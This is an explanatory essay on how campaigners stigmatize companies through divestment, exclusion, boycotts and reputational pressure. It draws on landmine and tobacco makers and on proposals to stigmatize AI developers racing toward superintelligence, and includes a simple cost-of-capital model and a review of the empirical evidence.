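# Stigmatizing companies through divestment, exclusion and reputational pressure, from weapons makers to AI developers

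## What it means to stigmatize a company

To stigmatize a company is to persuade people that its business is shameful, so that anyone who invests in it, insures it, buys from it or works for it also loses some standing. Campaigners have tried this with the makers of landmines, cluster munitions, nuclear weapons and cigarettes. In October 2025 the head of an American non-profit proposed stigmatizing the attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at nearly every kind of mental work.

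The proposal looks odd beside the best-known norms against a dangerous technology, because those norms address governments. Only states can join the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Under Articles I and II, states with nuclear weapons promise not to pass them to anyone or help other states make them, and states without them promise not to make or accept them. The nuclear taboo also concerns what governments do. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald (2005) defines it as a de facto prohibition on the first use of nuclear weapons, based on people's beliefs about such use rather than the mere fact that nobody has used the weapons since 1945. She credits much of its growth to a grassroots antinuclear movement, the United Nations and states without the bomb, which pushed for it over the steady objections of the US government. Even the grassroots movement was trying to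 change state policy, and a government can keep its warheads without customers or shareholders.

On 22 October 2025, more than 700 scientists, political figures and celebrities signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep control of it, and the public strongly supports going ahead. Its preamble defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" and describes building it as the goal of many leading AI companies. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI labs*, names Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among those pursuing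 it.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president and a professor at MIT, told the Associated Press that he felt for the chief executives, who he thinks keep going because they fear a rival will overtake them (O'Brien, 2025, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*). He therefore thought it important to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the US government steps in. His plan still aims for government intervention and uses shame to bring it about.

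### Stigma, bad reputation and broken laws

The modern idea of stigma comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who in 1963 described it as a "deeply discrediting" attribute that reduces a whole person to a tainted one. *A General Theory of Organizational Stigma* (Devers, Dewett and colleagues, 2009) extended the idea from people to organizations. It defines organizational stigma as a label that makes a particular group of stakeholders (people with dealings or an interest in the organization) see a deep-seated flaw in the organization. Company stigma, in this sense, is a widely shared judgement that a company's activity is shameful, so that dealing with the company discredits those who do it. Devers and colleagues call the discredit that spreads to associates "courtesy stigma". If it doesn't spread, the company faces only disapproval, and many people disapprove of companies whose products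 they use every day.

Devers and colleagues describe reputation as a signal of quality that sets a firm apart from its rivals, whereas stigma groups it with others in a bad category. Stigma also involves feelings such as disgust or fear, which a poor reputation need not. When an AI developer ships an unreliable model, its competitors pick up the customers it loses, but they lose too if people come to regard racing to superintelligence as disgraceful. A campaign that damages only one developer's reputation could therefore put a different company in the lead without slowing the race.

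Stigma is also distinct from illegality. Cigarette makers are stigmatized although their product is lawful, and a company can miss a filing deadline without anyone feeling ashamed to know its directors. Helms, Patterson and Hudson (2019), in *Let's Not "Taint" Stigma Research With Legitimacy, Please*, argue that an organization can even be stigmatized and legitimate at the same time. Legitimacy means general acceptance as proper, which is broader than legality.

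A state norm such as the nuclear taboo differs from stigma against a company in whom it addresses and in what it forbids. Tannenwald points out that the taboo does not entirely rule out acquiring nuclear weapons or openly preparing to use them. The signatories of the superintelligence statement want to stop development, which is much more than the taboo has required of the nuclear powers.

Link and Phelan (2001), in *Conceptualizing Stigma*, define stigma as labelling, stereotyping, separation, loss of status and discrimination occurring together. They add that stigma takes hold only when somebody exercises power. Opinion polls show very little about whether a company has acquired a stigma in this sense. In polling that the Future of Life Institute released with its statement, as Nolan reports, 64% of US adults agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe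 and controllable, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The campaign's organizer ran the poll, but even setting that aside, the answers show agreement with a policy, not whether a respondent would think less of a neighbour who took a job at OpenAI.

Scholars now use "stigma" for the outcome and "stigmatization" for the process, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *What Hells Angels and drag queens can teach us about stigma*. Devers and colleagues suggest that the process starts when a single stakeholder decides that a practice violates deeply held values, concludes that it is typical of the whole company, and begins to vilify the company. The label becomes a stigma once a critical mass of the same stakeholder group, such as customers, accepts it and it keeps spreading on its own. The researchers propose that this is more likely when the practice looks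 severe, the company seems able to control it, the group already thinks alike, and the accuser has high status. They base these propositions on earlier research and do not test them.

The superintelligence campaign has high-status accusers, including a Nobel laureate and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. They allege harms up to human extinction, but these lie in the future, while the disasters that Devers and colleagues use as examples had already happened. The campaign's weak point is whether the companies can control what they do. People tend to pity those who cannot help what they do and blame those who can, and Tegmark's own sympathy for executives trapped in a race encourages pity. But an organization may be stigmatized even when people don't think it caused the problem. Users of the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey did not think it had caused the homelessness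 in its facilities, but they held it responsible for solving the problem, and its standing with them suffered over a decade.

### Shame for an event and shame for the business itself

Hudson (2008), in *Against all odds*, distinguishes event stigma, which follows an event such as a fraud or an oil spill, from core stigma, which attaches to what an organization is or does in the ordinary course of business. An organization can recover from event stigma but not from core stigma.

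Recoverable stigma can still be severe. After the Enron scandal, clients left the auditor Arthur Andersen because they worried about how the people they answered to would see them, and the firm is now defunct. Men's bathhouses face core stigma, which is disapproval of what they are. Hudson and Okhuysen (2009), in *Not with a Ten-Foot Pole*, found that the bathhouses survive by managing their business so that little of the stigma reaches their customers, suppliers and regulators. A company can apparently operate under core stigma for a long time, but it cannot end it by apologizing.

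It is unclear which kind of stigma the superintelligence campaigners want. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the statement, described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. On that reading, the stigma attaches to building superintelligence recklessly, and a developer could remove it by behaving better. Others may hold that no company should attempt to build superintelligence at all. Tannenwald records a similar dispute over nuclear weapons. The traditional military argument was that technology is morally neutral and only its use matters, but the view that prevailed after a struggle was that any use of nuclear weapons is wrong. She stresses that people had to create the line between nuclear and conventional weapons and then defend it. A core stigma on superintelligence would need a similar line, but a model on its way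 to outperforming everyone is much harder to recognize than a warhead.

Companies, unlike individuals, can also escape stigma by getting rid of the part that attracts it. Devers and colleagues note that Lehman Brothers and Capital One closed their subprime lending units during the American mortgage collapse to distance themselves from the stigma. Alphabet could in principle sell its AI laboratory, but OpenAI would have little left if it did the same. Either company could more easily drop a disreputable term and carry on with the work. O'Brien observes that some people say "superintelligence" where others say "artificial general intelligence".

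### Five routes by which stigma can reach a firm

Hudson, Patterson and Dong (2025) write in *Organizational Stigma* that stigma is "in the eye of the beholder", and beholders often disagree. When Devers and colleagues wrote, labour activists called the retailer Wal-Mart evil, while many customers and financial analysts praised it. It therefore makes sense to ask, for each group a company depends on, under what conditions that group's disapproval would hurt the company.

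Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury (2013) suggest that stigma scares away a company's suppliers, customers and potential employees, makes politicians keep their distance, and leads shareholders to demand changes in its leadership. The environmental charity WWF-UK helped to fund their University of Oxford report, *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign*.

Investors who object to a company can refuse to hold its shares, or keep them and press for new directors. Refusing does the company little financial harm if indifferent investors buy what the objectors sell, and Ansar and colleagues expected most shares sold for moral reasons to find such buyers quickly. It hurts the company when it has to keep raising money and the remaining investors share the objectors' doubts, or at least expect the stigma to reduce future earnings. Those investors would then ask for a higher return before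 funding the company, which raises its cost of capital. Pressing for new directors requires votes, and a founder who controls most of them can outvote everyone else.

Insurers and lenders have leverage over a company that cannot build or operate without them and cannot easily replace them. Ansar and colleagues thought that the big fossil fuel companies would mostly find other lenders. They made exceptions for borrowers in countries with thin financial markets, where the exit of a leading local bank reduces the total credit available, and for very large projects in technically or politically difficult places. By the same reasoning, a bank's refusal to lend would do little harm to a company that can pay for its data centres out of profits. An insurer's refusal matters if a law, a contract or a lender requires the company to be insured. Otherwise the company can bear the risk itself.

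Stigma can hurt a company through its customers only if they share the judgement against it or answer to people who do, as Arthur Andersen's clients did. They must also account for enough of its revenue to matter and have an acceptable substitute. To affect the race to superintelligence, customers have to choose a substitute from outside the group of targeted companies or do without. Switching from one frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) to another's chatbot hurts the first company but doesn't affect the race.

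Employees carry courtesy stigma more directly than anyone, since the employer's name goes on their CVs. Their disapproval hurts the company when their skills are scarce, they have other jobs to go to, and higher pay would not persuade them to stay, because a rich company can offer uneasy staff more money. As with customers, where they go matters a great deal. A researcher who leaves one frontier developer for a competitor still uses the same skills to build frontier AI.

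Tegmark ultimately hopes to move legislators. Ansar and colleagues argue that politicians prefer "clean" firms because they fear losing their own reputations or seats, and that a government may shut a stigmatized company out of public tenders and licences. According to a University of Cambridge report on fossil fuel divestment, supporters argue that stigma counteracts the companies' political and financial power and changes how the public talks about them, which creates the conditions for political change. Critics in the same report call divestment a hollow gesture. Stigma can lead to legislation only if legislators expect to lose more by standing with the companies than by acting against them, even after the companies have lobbied and spent money to defend themselves. Legislators also need a definition of what they want to restrict and legal authority over enough of the firms pursuing it.

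This last route can work even if the company needs nothing from the people who object to it. A campaign could fail to persuade any lender or customer and still succeed through a statute, so a steady share price is weak evidence that stigma has failed. But this argument can also excuse any campaign that has no visible effect. Using it fairly requires checking whether a law was passed and looking for signs that the disrepute came first and influenced the people who voted.

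### Exclusion, divestment, engagement and boycott

Divestment means selling shares or bonds one already holds, usually for a publicly stated reason. In May 1990 Harvard's president, Derek Bok, announced that the university had sold nearly $58 million of investments in tobacco companies, citing the dangers of smoking and the marketing of cigarettes to teenagers.

Exclusion is a standing rule not to hold a company's shares or bonds. Without such a rule, a later manager can buy back shares that were sold in a divestment. Ansar and colleagues describe a Massachusetts law that combined divestment with exclusion by requiring complete divestment from tobacco and barring future holdings.

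Engagement means keeping the shares and using votes and talks to change what the company does. For example, a pension fund might stay invested in an oil producer and press it to plan for net-zero emissions. But remaining a shareholder conflicts with any attempt to make owning the shares look shameful.

In a boycott, people refuse to buy from or deal with a company, or with its partners. Hudson and colleagues cite a 2003 *Washington Post* report on opponents of abortion clinics who threatened to boycott the contractors before the clinics were built. The opponents were trying to add a financial cost to courtesy stigma, the stigma that spreads to those who associate with a stigmatized company.

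Investors can exclude companies based on their products or their conduct. A product-based criterion excludes every company that makes a given product, however well it behaves, so it suits a business that people consider inherently shameful. Under a conduct-based criterion, the investor judges each company's behavior case by case, and a company can get off the list by reforming. Russell's description of the superintelligence statement as a demand for adequate safety measures fits a conduct-based criterion.

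## What selling shares does to a company's finances

When a pension fund sells shares in a listed company, another investor buys them and pays the fund. The company neither gains nor loses cash, because it collected its money when it first issued the shares. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) describes two ways the sale could still matter. The new owners could press the company to behave better than the old owners did, but that is unlikely if the old owners sold because they cared more than most about its behavior. Or the sale could lower the share price and so raise the company's cost of capital.

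The seller has to accept a slightly lower price to find a buyer. Someone who pays less for the same future profits expects a higher return, and the company's managers should measure new projects against that return. A data centre that will probably earn 9% a year is worth building if investors require 8.9%, but not if they require 9.1%. A company that issues new shares at the lower price also has to give up a larger stake to raise the same cash. The size of both effects depends on how far the price falls.

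### How much more the remaining investors require

Suppose all investors want high returns, have the same aversion to risk, γ, and can borrow or lend at a safe rate. They can hold the target company's shares, which make up a fraction w of the market, and the rest of the market. The target's returns have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with those of the rest of the market. Investors who own a fraction h of all wealth refuse to hold the target's shares.

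Part of the target's return moves with the rest of the market, and an investor who buys more of the target can offset the risk from that part by holding less of everything else. The remaining risk can't be offset within the market. Its variance is σ²(1−ρ²), where σ² is the variance of the target's return and ρ is the correlation between that return and the rest of the market's. An investor who puts a fraction x of their wealth into the target therefore requires an extra return of γ·x·σ²·(1−ρ²), where γ is the investor's risk aversion.

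Without exclusion everyone holds the target at its market weight, so x equals w. With exclusion, the same shares have to fit into the portfolios of investors who own only 1−h of the wealth, so x rises to w/(1−h). The difference between the two is w·h/(1−h), which means that the required return goes up by

γ · w · σ² · (1−ρ²) · h/(1−h)

The required return on everything else stays the same, because the excluders buy more of it as a partial substitute for the target and the remaining investors sell them exactly that amount. The formula is approximate because a falling share price would also shrink w a little.

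This example uses γ = 3, σ = 0.3, ρ = 0.8 and h = 0.1, where h = 0.1 means that investors with a tenth of all wealth refuse to hold the target. A target that makes up 0.5% of the market then pays about 0.5 basis points more for its capital (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point), and one that makes up 25% pays about 27 basis points more. The table also gives the results for a higher correlation.

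| Target's share of the market | Rise in required return, ρ = 0.8 | Rise in required return, ρ = 0.93 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 basis points | 0.2 basis points |
| 10% | 11 basis points | 4 basis points |
| 25% | 27 basis points | 10 basis points |

Even an extra required return of 27 basis points has only a modest effect on the share price. If investors already require 12% a year and the company's profits grow at 4%, the price falls by about 3%. But h/(1−h) rises steeply as more wealth excludes the target. If half of all wealth did so, the extra return would be 243 basis points, a serious increase for the company.

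*The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001) models the same mechanism with polluting firms that can pay to clean up. A firm cleans up only when its higher cost of capital outweighs the cost of reforming. With realistic numbers, green investors had to control more than 20% of funds before any polluter reformed, and at the time they controlled at most 10%. Raising h from 10% to 20% more than doubles h/(1−h), so the two models give effects in the same direction and of roughly the same size. The threshold must be higher for a company that would have to give up its main business.

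Berk and van Binsbergen's 2023 slides use a formula of the same form, but replace γ·σ² with the 6% a year that American shares have historically earned above safe assets. In their baseline, socially conscious investors hold 2% of the money, the targeted companies make up 27% of the market, and the correlation is 0.93. The cost of capital then rises by 0.44 basis points. If socially conscious investors hold 33%, the highest estimate they found, it rises by 10.6 basis points. They argue that these investors would need more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect.

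The example above gives divestment a larger effect than their calibration does. Its γ·σ² is 27% rather than 6%, mostly because its target is twice as volatile as theirs. With 6%, the target at a quarter of the market would pay 6 basis points more instead of 27.

### Why AI companies differ from brewers

If a few funds refuse to own a small brewer, other investors can absorb its shares with little effect on their portfolios, but a group of AI-exposed companies worth a quarter of the market is harder to absorb. In the example, the remaining investors would have to put almost 28% of their wealth into the group, and they would want compensation for that concentration.

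The shares of very large companies also tend to move with the market, partly because so many other companies sell to them or buy from them. The more closely a target's shares track the rest of the market, the better the two substitute for each other, and the smaller the incentive investors need to swap one for the other. Van Binsbergen told Knowledge at Wharton that some investors will hold more "dirty" stocks "for almost no inducement". But his correlation of 0.93 comes from broad portfolios spread over many industries, and a narrower group of AI companies could well have a lower correlation with the rest of the market.

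The cost to investors of excluding a company grows with the square of its weight in the market. In the example with ρ = 0.8, excluding a quarter of the market leaves an investor as badly off as losing about 0.37% of their portfolio every year, while excluding a company that makes up 0.5% of the market costs almost nothing. Investors therefore have the most reason not to exclude the target that exclusion could hurt most, and a campaign against large AI companies should expect a smaller h than a campaign against tobacco.

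Past exclusions cost investors relatively little. *Financing Our Final Hour* (Kemp, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison showing that portfolios without fossil fuels performed about as well as portfolios with them from 1927 to 2016. It also cites an analysis of the S&P 500 which found that leaving out any one of nine sectors made no significant difference over three decades. Trustees cannot safely assume the same of AI companies, which have driven much of the market's recent growth.

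### What happened to share prices

Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, studied the boycott of apartheid South Africa, which they call the most important legislative and shareholder boycott up to that time. They found little discernible effect on the value of banks and corporations with South African operations, or on South Africa's own financial markets, either when legislators or shareholders announced new pressure or when companies announced that they were leaving the country. They attribute this to how little business the companies did there. They also found weak evidence that institutions bought more of a company's shares once it had left.

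Other economists disagree even about whether leaving South Africa raised or lowered companies' share prices. Posnikoff (1997) reported gains, while Wright and Ferris (1997) reported losses. Such studies choose different dates for the departure and measure returns over periods of different lengths, so no single study can settle the question.

The campaign against companies operating in Sudan looks more effective. *When Does a Stock Boycott Work*, which covers the campaign up to 2012, found that companies targeted more intensely had fewer owners and lower share prices, and that the campaign affected their policies and activities in Sudan. But this is an association, and campaigners presumably put the most pressure on the companies most involved in Sudan, whose shares might have done poorly anyway.

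*The price of sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) reports by far the largest effect. It compared American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies ("sin companies") with companies in similar industries, such as food, soft drinks and restaurants. Institutions held about 23% of the sin companies' shares, against 28% for the others. From 1965 to 2006, sin shares returned 0.26 to 0.29 percentage points a month more than comparable shares. Without tobacco, the extra return was 0.21 points a month, or about 2.5 points a year. Investors priced the sin companies 15–20% lower relative to measures such as earnings and book value. In Canada and seven European countries, the extra return was also about 2.5 points a year, although the statistical evidence there is weaker.

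An extra 2.5% a year is several hundred times what the formula gives for a target at 0.5% of the market. One reason may be that the formula assumes investors on both sides are equally willing to take risks. Hong and Kacperczyk suggest that large, patient institutions leave and more cautious individuals replace them, which would make the discount bigger. They also think too few investors buy the discounted shares to remove the discount, although mutual funds and independent advisers in their data did not avoid sin shares. But sin companies also face more lawsuits, and investors would want compensation for that risk even without any stigma, so the whole 2.5% should not be attributed to stigma.

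The history of tobacco suggests that investors who own shares while an industry is becoming disreputable take the loss, and those who buy afterwards get a bargain. Tobacco shares trailed the market by about 3% a year from 1947, when the first seriously damaging health reports came out, to 1965. After that, they began to earn higher returns. Hong and Kacperczyk caution that much else about the business changed over those years.

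Berk and van Binsbergen tested their own estimate on an American index of companies that meet social and environmental standards, using its membership from 2002 to 2021. A company's share price rose by about 0.24% when it joined, which they could not distinguish from zero, and members' average returns hardly differed from those of other companies. A test like this could never detect an effect as small as 0.44 basis points, so it is more useful for ruling out a large effect. It also provides little evidence about what happens when many investors shun a group of companies at once.

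Raising a company's cost of capital can also backfire. Hartzmark and Shue's *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (2022) found that high-emission companies became considerably dirtier when their cost of capital rose, while companies that were already clean barely improved when theirs fell. A manufacturer short of cash may keep an old furnace because a cleaner one takes years to pay for itself. An AI developer short of cash might cut its safety research before it cuts its next model, but that is a guess by analogy from data on emissions.

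### Selling the shares or voting them

If selling has so little effect, concerned shareholders might do better to keep their shares and vote. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares the two options in a model where some investors give a little weight to other people's welfare.

A shareholder who owns a millionth of a company might vote on whether it should spend $10 million to prevent $15 million of harm to outsiders. The measure would cost her $10 and leave everyone else about $5 million better off in total, so she votes for it even if she cares only very slightly about strangers. If most shareholders are like her, the company does what is best for society. Selling her shares would accomplish much less, because selfish investors would buy them and undo most of the effect. In the model, selling produces the best outcome only if everybody cares a good deal about others.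 But when most investors are purely selfish, the responsible ones lose every vote, and selling is more effective than voting, though it usually still falls short of the best outcome.

Berk and van Binsbergen also recommend buying shares and using the votes. This works only if shareholders have enough votes to win and agree about the harm. At some AI developers they don't have enough votes. They also disagree about the harm. The woman in the example knows that $15 million is at stake, but investors in AI disagree about whether superintelligence would kill them or make them rich. A shareholder who expects superintelligence to go well would vote to keep developing it even if she cared about strangers as much as about herself.

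### If the share price was never the point

Many campaigners would accept most of this and say that they never meant to move the share price. Ansar and colleagues expected indifferent investors to buy most of the shares, and thought stigma a much greater threat to fossil fuel companies than the sales. They reported that almost every divestment campaign they reviewed had won restrictive legislation. Kemp and colleagues likewise call the financial damage to tobacco, gambling and arms companies negligible. They describe divestment as public shaming meant to make companies pariahs and so expose them to stricter government policy.

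South Africa supports this view. Share prices barely moved, but the US Congress imposed sanctions in 1986 over President Reagan's veto, and Kemp and colleagues credit student protests with forcing IBM, Ford, General Motors and Exxon Mobil out of the country. However, these companies did little business in South Africa, which explains why their share prices didn't react and also meant that leaving cost them little. By contrast, a frontier developer that stopped trying to build more capable AI would be giving up what its investors paid for.

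Fossil fuels are a harder test, because there too the campaign attacks the companies' main business. The movement grew out of a student campaign at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania that dates back to 2011. By 2022, 1,508 institutions worth $40.43 trillion together had pledged to divest. The total sounds enormous, but it is the size of the institutions and not the value of what they sold. Some of them gave up only coal, and many limited their pledge to the 200 companies with the largest reserves. Kemp and colleagues concede that the campaign has done the companies comparatively little financial harm. (Coal companies have also had trouble with insurers and lenders, which is a separate kind of pressure.)

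For the indirect effects, the chapter relies on a study by Bergman, who concluded that the movement had significantly changed public discourse. That is some evidence of stigma, but it doesn't show that legislators passed a law because the companies had become disreputable. The lawsuits in the chapter don't show this either. Most cases connected with fossil fuel divestment had failed, and the notable success, in which 900 Dutch citizens and the Urgenda Foundation forced their government to improve its emissions cuts, did not depend on anyone selling shares. The chapter is also not a neutral source, since one of the people who wrote it helped to bring about the University of Cambridge's decision to divest. On this evidence, the campaign made it harder for universities to defend owning oil shares, but it is unclear whether it also made it harder for governments to support oil companies.

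### The dispute over AI shares

In August 2026 people worried about AI were debating online whether to own shares in the companies building it. Sceptics of divestment thought its effect would be far too small to matter when investors everywhere were eager to invest in AI, and they feared that safety organizations would waste effort on it. One sceptic planned to keep buying index funds that include AI companies. He reasoned that his purchases would not noticeably move the price, and that the savings would give him more time for safety research and for calling his representative in Congress. Another argument for investing was that the profits could buy computing power for safety work when it matters most.

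Their opponents answered that an industry is easier to regulate when it is less profitable and less popular, and that campaigners can divest and lobby at the same time. They thought investments by well-known critics of AI were especially damaging, because they make the industry look respectable. They also argued that investing in AI makes no sense as insurance against extinction, since nobody would be alive to use the money. One of the sceptics did see a psychological reason not to invest, since people whose savings depend on AI may talk themselves out of supporting a pause, but thought that not investing too much would mostly solve this.

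The sceptics are right that a private person's savings have almost no effect on a company's share price. The opponents replied that even a tiny increase in the risk of extinction is very bad. But the safety work that the savings pay for could also slightly reduce that risk, and neither side had an estimate of which effect is larger.

Their deeper disagreement is about how other investors respond. The sceptics assumed that if one person declines to invest, the company raises most of the money from someone else. Their opponents thought that investors follow one another, so one person's decision to invest or refuse encourages others to do the same. The formula has the sceptics' assumption built in, because its investors consider only risk and return and buy more when the price drops. If investors copy each other instead, a public refusal by a respected fund could have a much larger effect than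 the formula predicts, though a quiet sale from a personal account still would not.

Even the advocates of divestment agreed that trading existing shares provides a company with almost no money. But a private developer receives the cash when it sells new shares in a funding round, as does a listed company when it issues shares or bonds. When employees or early backers of a private company sell shares they already own, the company gets nothing. If an investor turns down a funding round, the developer goes without that money until another investor provides it.

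When an investor refuses to fund a company, Berk and van Binsbergen expect others to fill the gap quickly if the project looks profitable. That seems right for a company with plenty of willing investors. But few investors can commit billions of dollars to one private company, so the share of them who refuse matters more than their share of the world's wealth. If three of the ten funds able to lead a round declined, the other seven would have to take larger and riskier stakes, and they could bargain for a lower price. A company could also borrow instead, as sin companies seem to do. Hong and Kacperczyk found that they carry about 19% more debt relative to their market value than a typical company, perhaps because outsiders find it harder to see who lends than who owns shares. A fund that excludes only a developer's listed shares can still finance it through a private round or a loan, where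 refusing would be most likely to cost the developer money.

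## Landmine and cluster munition makers, 1996 to today

An antipersonnel landmine explodes when somebody steps on it or catches its tripwire, often years after soldiers laid it. In the mid-1990s mines killed or maimed more than 26,000 people a year, almost all of them civilians, and some of the most popular types cost as little as $3. Human Rights Watch's *Exposing the Source* (1997) names 47 US companies that had helped to make the mines, their components or the systems that deliver them. The organization offered the list as the basis for a "stigmatization" campaign to be run by the US Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of more than 180 groups.

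### Letters, invoices and a pledge

The companies were hard to identify because no American company built a mine from start to finish. The Pentagon contracted with one large company, which bought parts from many others, and final assembly often took place in army-owned plants. Human Rights Watch searched a commercial database of Pentagon contracts and filed freedom of information requests. Its best evidence came from a 1993–95 court case involving Accudyne, a Wisconsin mine maker whose invoices listed its suppliers. In April 1990, for example, Accudyne received 6,005 resistor networks from Allen-Bradley for a mine called the Volcano. The researchers eventually identified more than twice as many companies as the Pentagon had acknowledged.

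Human Rights Watch then wrote to each company, saying that it would publish the company's name and that campaigners would call on shareholders and other citizens to act. It asked the company to give up mine production before a deadline, and promised to release the names of those that did so at the same time as the main list. The pledge to give up production covered only future work, so a company could sign it without accepting blame for the past. Many companies reacted with surprise or denial, and the researchers sent them copies of the invoices.

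Human Rights Watch's *Recommendations* suggested several ways for supporters to put pressure on companies that refused to renounce mine-making. Supporters could buy shares to file resolutions, or sell their shares and tell the company why. They could also avoid the company's consumer products, hold vigils at its plants and tip off the local press. Human Rights Watch asked competitors not to take over the business that others gave up. It also wanted governments and the United Nations to withhold mine clearance contracts from any company that refused, since several of these companies were developing technology to find and destroy mines.

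When the names came out, 17 companies had made the pledge, 17 had declined in writing and 13 had not answered in writing. In *Fields of Nightmares*, Hogendoorn (1998) counted 19 pledges by the following March. He was a researcher at Human Rights Watch, and nearly everything known about the campaign comes from the people who ran it. In 2000 the campaigners wrote again to the companies that had refused. According to Human Rights Watch's *Production of Antipersonnel Mines*, Quantic Industries changed its mind and three others seemed to have gone out of business. General Electric, Raytheon, Lockheed Martin and Alliant Techsystems, the main American manufacturer, had still not signed.

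Motorola had been the first to sign a pledge. In 1995 a film crew recorded a Khmer Rouge guerrilla in Cambodia unscrewing the cap of a Chinese mine that contained a Motorola chip. The company began to investigate its exports. In May 1996 Human Rights Watch told Motorola that its components were also in American mines, and an internal audit confirmed this. In July Motorola promised to "do everything reasonably possible" to avoid knowingly selling any part intended for an antipersonnel mine, and it sent its plants a forty-page manual on the new policy. Many later pledges copied the wording of Motorola's promise.

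General Electric replied that it knew of "no active GE contracts or any current direct sales" involving makers of antipersonnel mines, but it did not answer the question in the letter and would not discuss the past or the future. Human Rights Watch had first noticed the company on a 1994 Pentagon list of mine and component suppliers. After another request, the company repeated its statement and called the list old and irrelevant to its current business. In February 1997 the Pentagon confirmed that General Electric had supplied circuit components for self-destructing mines. An Italian manufacturer also wrote that General Electric subsidiaries had supplied it with enough plastic powder and rubber for 1.6 million antipersonnel mines between 1979 and 1993.

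Raytheon, which had once supplied transistors for mines but had since sold that business, said its general practice was "not to broadly and formally renounce participation in businesses". Alliant Techsystems argued that campaigners should direct the stigma at governments that broke international law, and called it irresponsible to suggest that companies like itself had contributed to the world's landmine problem.

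### What the companies gave up

Most of the companies that signed pledges lost very little income, because nobody was ordering mines from them. Human Rights Watch believed that nobody had made antipersonnel mines in the United States since November 1996, five months before it published the names. Hogendoorn explains that US stockpiles were full. In October 1994, a Pentagon official had told a congressman that there were no plans to procure antipersonnel mines through at least fiscal year 2004. Mines did not appear to be a significant source of income for any US company, and Hogendoorn put the world market for conventional antipersonnel mines at only $50 million to $200 million a year.

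The pledges also can't explain why production stopped, because Alliant, the biggest manufacturer, never made one. In August 1996 it told Human Rights Watch that it expected to make no more self-destructing mines once it had replaced those fired in the 1991 Gulf War. The Pentagon had asked it to redesign the Volcano system to carry only antitank mines, and by 2000 the Army had bought 13,000 of these for about $46 million. The wider movement against landmines may well have reduced the Pentagon's demand for antipersonnel mines. Congress had suspended exports in 1992, and President Clinton had called for the mines' eventual elimination in 1994. But the movement was then putting pressure on a government, and most of that pressure came before the campaign against companies.

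Still, signing the pledge presumably had some drawback, since only 19 of 47 companies did so. AAI Corporation told Human Rights Watch that it did not make landmines and did not intend to. When the researchers congratulated it and proposed to list it among the companies renouncing mines, AAI replied, "We do not wish to be so named." A likely reason is that defence contractors don't want their main customer to think they are choosy about its orders.

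A few companies made concrete changes. Plastic Products, a small Minnesota company, told Accudyne that it would stop moulding parts for mines and return the tooling, making it harder to resume production. ASC Capacitors discontinued the component it had supplied.

Nobody knows whether the companies would keep their pledges if the Pentagon placed a new order. Later in 1997 Raytheon, which had refused to sign, acquired Hughes Aircraft, which had signed. The pledges may now be tested, since the Trump administration reversed earlier limits on landmine use in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026).

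### Why Motorola signed and Alliant did not

Motorola's pager and phone customers might have been horrified to learn that its chips also went into mines. The company could stop supplying mine makers and keep selling the same chips to everyone else. Because it promised only not to sell "knowingly", it also didn't have to trace every part through every distributor, which would be difficult for suppliers to AI developers too. Alliant sold weapons to a government that wanted them, and its customers would not think less of it for making mines. Calling mines immoral would also have invited questions about its other weapons.

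But the need to protect a consumer brand explains Motorola's decision better than it explains the whole list. General Electric, by far the most recognizable name, refused to sign. Most of the companies that signed, such as the capacitor maker Kemet, sold parts to other manufacturers and had no public reputation to protect, though some had a famous parent. Human Rights Watch's *U.S. Companies Renouncing Future Involvement in Antipersonnel Mine Production* shows that Hughes Aircraft belonged to General Motors, and the chipmaker Siliconix to Daimler-Benz. The component makers could generally do without the mine business easily, but that was not always enough to persuade them to sign. Vishay, which made standard electronic parts, said it could not control where they ended up and hinted that it might sue over false statements about the company.

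The clearest case of exposure changing a company's decision is Dyno Nobel, an explosives company in Utah. At first it reserved the right to supply mine components again in "unforeseeable and demonstrably legitimate" circumstances. Then the news reached Norway, whose government owned a majority of the parent company and had banned mine production at home. Norwegian journalists asked whether the government would let an American subsidiary get around the ban, and within days Dyno Nobel promised never to make the components again.

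### From banning the weapon to banning the investment

In December 1997 more than 120 governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa, including 33 whose countries had produced mines. The treaty forbids members to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. A government that joins has to stop every manufacturer on its territory, including those that would have ignored campaigners. Human Rights Watch (2024) credits the treaty with a drop in production, a virtual end to transfers and the destruction of more than 55 million stockpiled mines. But its own researchers had found no major exports for more than two years before April 1997, so the treaty probably did more to keep the trade from recovering than to end it.

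A second treaty, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, covers bombs, rockets and shells that open in the air and scatter smaller explosives over a wide area. Many of these fail to explode on landing and then lie in fields like landmines. Article 1 forbids member states to use, make, stockpile or transfer the weapons, or to assist, encourage or induce anyone else to do so.

Campaigners say that a bank that lends to a manufacturer is assisting production and so falls under the ban on assistance. Michel Uiterwaal of PAX, a Dutch peace organization, argues in Stop Explosive Investments' *Last remaining U.S. producers declare having ended cluster bomb production* that "without money there can be no production". This argument is more convincing for loans and new shares than for shares bought from another investor. A manufacturer may also earn most of its money from other products, as Textron,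 an American cluster bomb maker, did from aircraft and vehicles.

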